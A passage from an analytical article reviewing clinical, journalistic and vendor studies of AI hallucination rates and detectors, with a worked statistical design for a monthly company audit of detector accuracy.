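Clinical studies come closer to human-checked evidence, but their samples are small. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers planted possible diagnoses that patients' records supposedly didn't support, and an automatic evaluator checked whether these reappeared in summaries of the records. A clinician on the team then reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without seeing the evaluator's labels. The evaluator had caught all ten reappearances the clinician found, but ten out of ten is still compatible with a detection rate of only 72%. The clinician also judged only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses to be unsupported. The notes containing the planted diagnoses were synthetic additions to hospital records that predate language models.

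*From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) scores passages of clinical summaries by how strongly the model's attention links them to the source. The score's AUROC was 0.767 for HuatuoGPT-7B, a medical model, but 0.586 for the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. Of the 20 Qwen3-8B passages that the score ranked as most suspicious, 15 (75%) were unfaithful, which the paper describes as useful for choosing what to review. With so few passages, the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 89%.

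*CuraView* (2026) ran its detector on discharge summaries that another medical model, Meditron-7B, had written for 25 patients. The detector flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%), but no doctor checked them, and the paper rightly calls the figure a screening estimate. If the detector catches 80% of bad sentences, the true rate of bad sentences would be 27% if it wrongly flags 10% of good ones, but only 8% if it wrongly flags 25%.

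Clinicians may also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that strict source checking treats a doctor's legitimate inferences as hallucinations. It cites hallucination rates of 15% to 35% for clinical notes and says that such studies typically use strict criteria. The paper appears to be a vendor's work, based on the reference list of *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), and a company that sells note-writing software has an interest in the looser definition. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* is about omissions, which a hallucination score isn't designed to catch. For example, a note that leaves out an allergy can be dangerous even if every sentence in it is faithful to the source.

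*HalluDetect* (2025) compares chatbots in simulated conversations about consumer law. It counts the hallucinations its own detector finds in each chat, so the ranking's accuracy depends on the detector making similar mistakes with every chatbot.

### What journalists found

The largest human-checked sample is in news. It comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated with the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers from May and June 2025.

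They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, but that figure includes missing context, opinions presented as facts, and answers with no sources, so it is not a hallucination rate. Sourcing problems were significant in 31% of answers, and some were faithfulness errors, where the cited page doesn't support the claim. The closest figure to a measure of factual correctness is the 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems, meaning errors that could materially mislead a reader, but even that includes misquotations and outdated information.

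The 20% figure has a sampling margin of error of about 1.5 points if the answers are independent. The real uncertainty is larger, because the answers cover only 30 questions and some were much harder than others. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of the answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The questions came from real searches and weren't meant to trick the assistants, but each prompt also asked for a particular broadcaster's content, which ordinary users rarely do. Project teams checked every significant issue a journalist reported, which would remove false alarms but do less to find errors the journalists missed.

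No detector scored these answers, so the study can't show whether a lightweight evaluator would have caught the errors. It does suggest that an error rate of 20%, as in the first example above, is plausible for a real product.

The figures are also getting old, because the assistants have changed models since the study. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted them in July 2026. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between its first study and this one. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, describes a Polish replication with results similar to the international ones.

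More recent checks use different questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that, on 30 questions built around Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda, chatbots rejected false claims roughly three quarters of the time. This measures how well they resist a false premise, not how often their ordinary answers are wrong. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and rated the answers by hand. It found that the answers were mostly reliable but included outdated facts and some inconsistency over time, so a check on a single day can mislead.

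### Vendors' evidence and the missing link to users

Vendors make stronger claims on weaker evidence. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a checking system from the software company FlowX. Its case study is explicitly hypothetical, and its experiment tests a simplified copy of the system on RAGTruth, without the product's language-model judge. The threshold was at least set on separate training answers. Neither the case study nor the experiment is evidence that FlowX's customers see fewer hallucinations.

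Weights & Biases' *Hallucination Scorer*, a page about a developer tool, reports that the company chose the free version of Vectara's checker because it had an F1 of 0.66 on test data, the same as GPT-4o-mini. The data combined RAGTruth with financial questions for which another model had been asked to write wrong answers. This was a reasonable way to choose a first version of a product, but the test didn't include customers' answers.

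None of these studies connects an evaluator's scores with corrections, complaints or harm to users. Companies may have such data but keep it private. Based on the published evidence, a low score can be a reason to check an answer, but that evidence doesn't show how many bad outcomes a given detector prevents.

### A monthly audit

A company can collect much of the missing evidence itself. Suppose its assistant gives 10,000 answers a month and the detector flags 1,210 of them, as in the 3% example. Checking 600 of them each month could work like this:

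1. Store every answer with its source text, its score, the time, and the versions of the model and detector.
2. Draw 200 flagged and 400 passed answers at random from the whole month.
3. Mix them together and have people grade them against a written definition of an error, without seeing the scores. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the grading form displayed the judge's verdict, which the paper says pulls people towards agreeing with it.
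4. Have a second person regrade every answer marked bad and a random selection of those marked good.
5. Weight each group by its share of the month's answers to calculate the error rate.

Suppose the graders find 40 bad answers among the 200 flagged ones and 3 among the 400 passed ones. The flagged group then contains about 1,210 × 0.20 = 242 bad answers, and the passed group about 8,790 × 0.0075 = 66. That makes about 308 bad answers in 10,000, an error rate of 3.1%, and the detection rate is 242/308, or 79%.

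| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are correct | 20% | 15% to 26% |
| Share of passed answers that are bad | 0.75% | 0.3% to 2.2% |
| Overall error rate | 3.1% | 2.3% to 4.5% |

The first two intervals use Wilson's method, which works better than the usual plus-or-minus formula when errors are rare. The third interval combines the first two. A simple random sample of 600 answers would give a slightly wider interval for the error rate, about 1.9% to 4.7%, and include only about 73 flagged answers.

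The detection rate is much less certain. The passed answers could contain from 22 to 192 errors, so even if the figure for flagged answers were exact, the detection rate could be anywhere from 56% to 92%. Combining three months with the same result, for a total of 9 errors in 1,200 passed answers, narrows the interval for the passed group to between 0.4% and 1.4%, but this is valid only if neither the model nor the detector changed during those months.

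Graders' mistakes also matter most in the passed group. If a grader wrongly marks one good answer in 200 as bad, that alone produces two of the three errors found there, so a second person should confirm all three. At five minutes an answer, the first grading takes 50 hours. A small company could check 300 answers and accept wider intervals, but it should keep sampling the passed group, because the errors the detector misses are all there.

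The overall figures can hide differences between users. Mittal and Mittal describe choosing a detector as deciding how to distribute errors across users and situations. If a tenth of the customers write in Hindi, a sample of 400 passed answers will include only about 40 for Hindi writers, too few to reveal a problem, so the company should sample that group separately.

The company can compare scores with outcomes for all 10,000 answers, because counting complaints doesn't require graders. Suppose users saw the flagged answers too, and complained within 30 days about 24 of the 1,210 flagged answers (2.0%) and 44 of the 8,790 passed ones (0.5%). The score would be related to something users notice. If the two complaint rates were the same but graders still found far more errors among the flagged answers, the errors might be harmless or hard to spot. Someone would have to follow up a sample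 of the bad answers to find out which.
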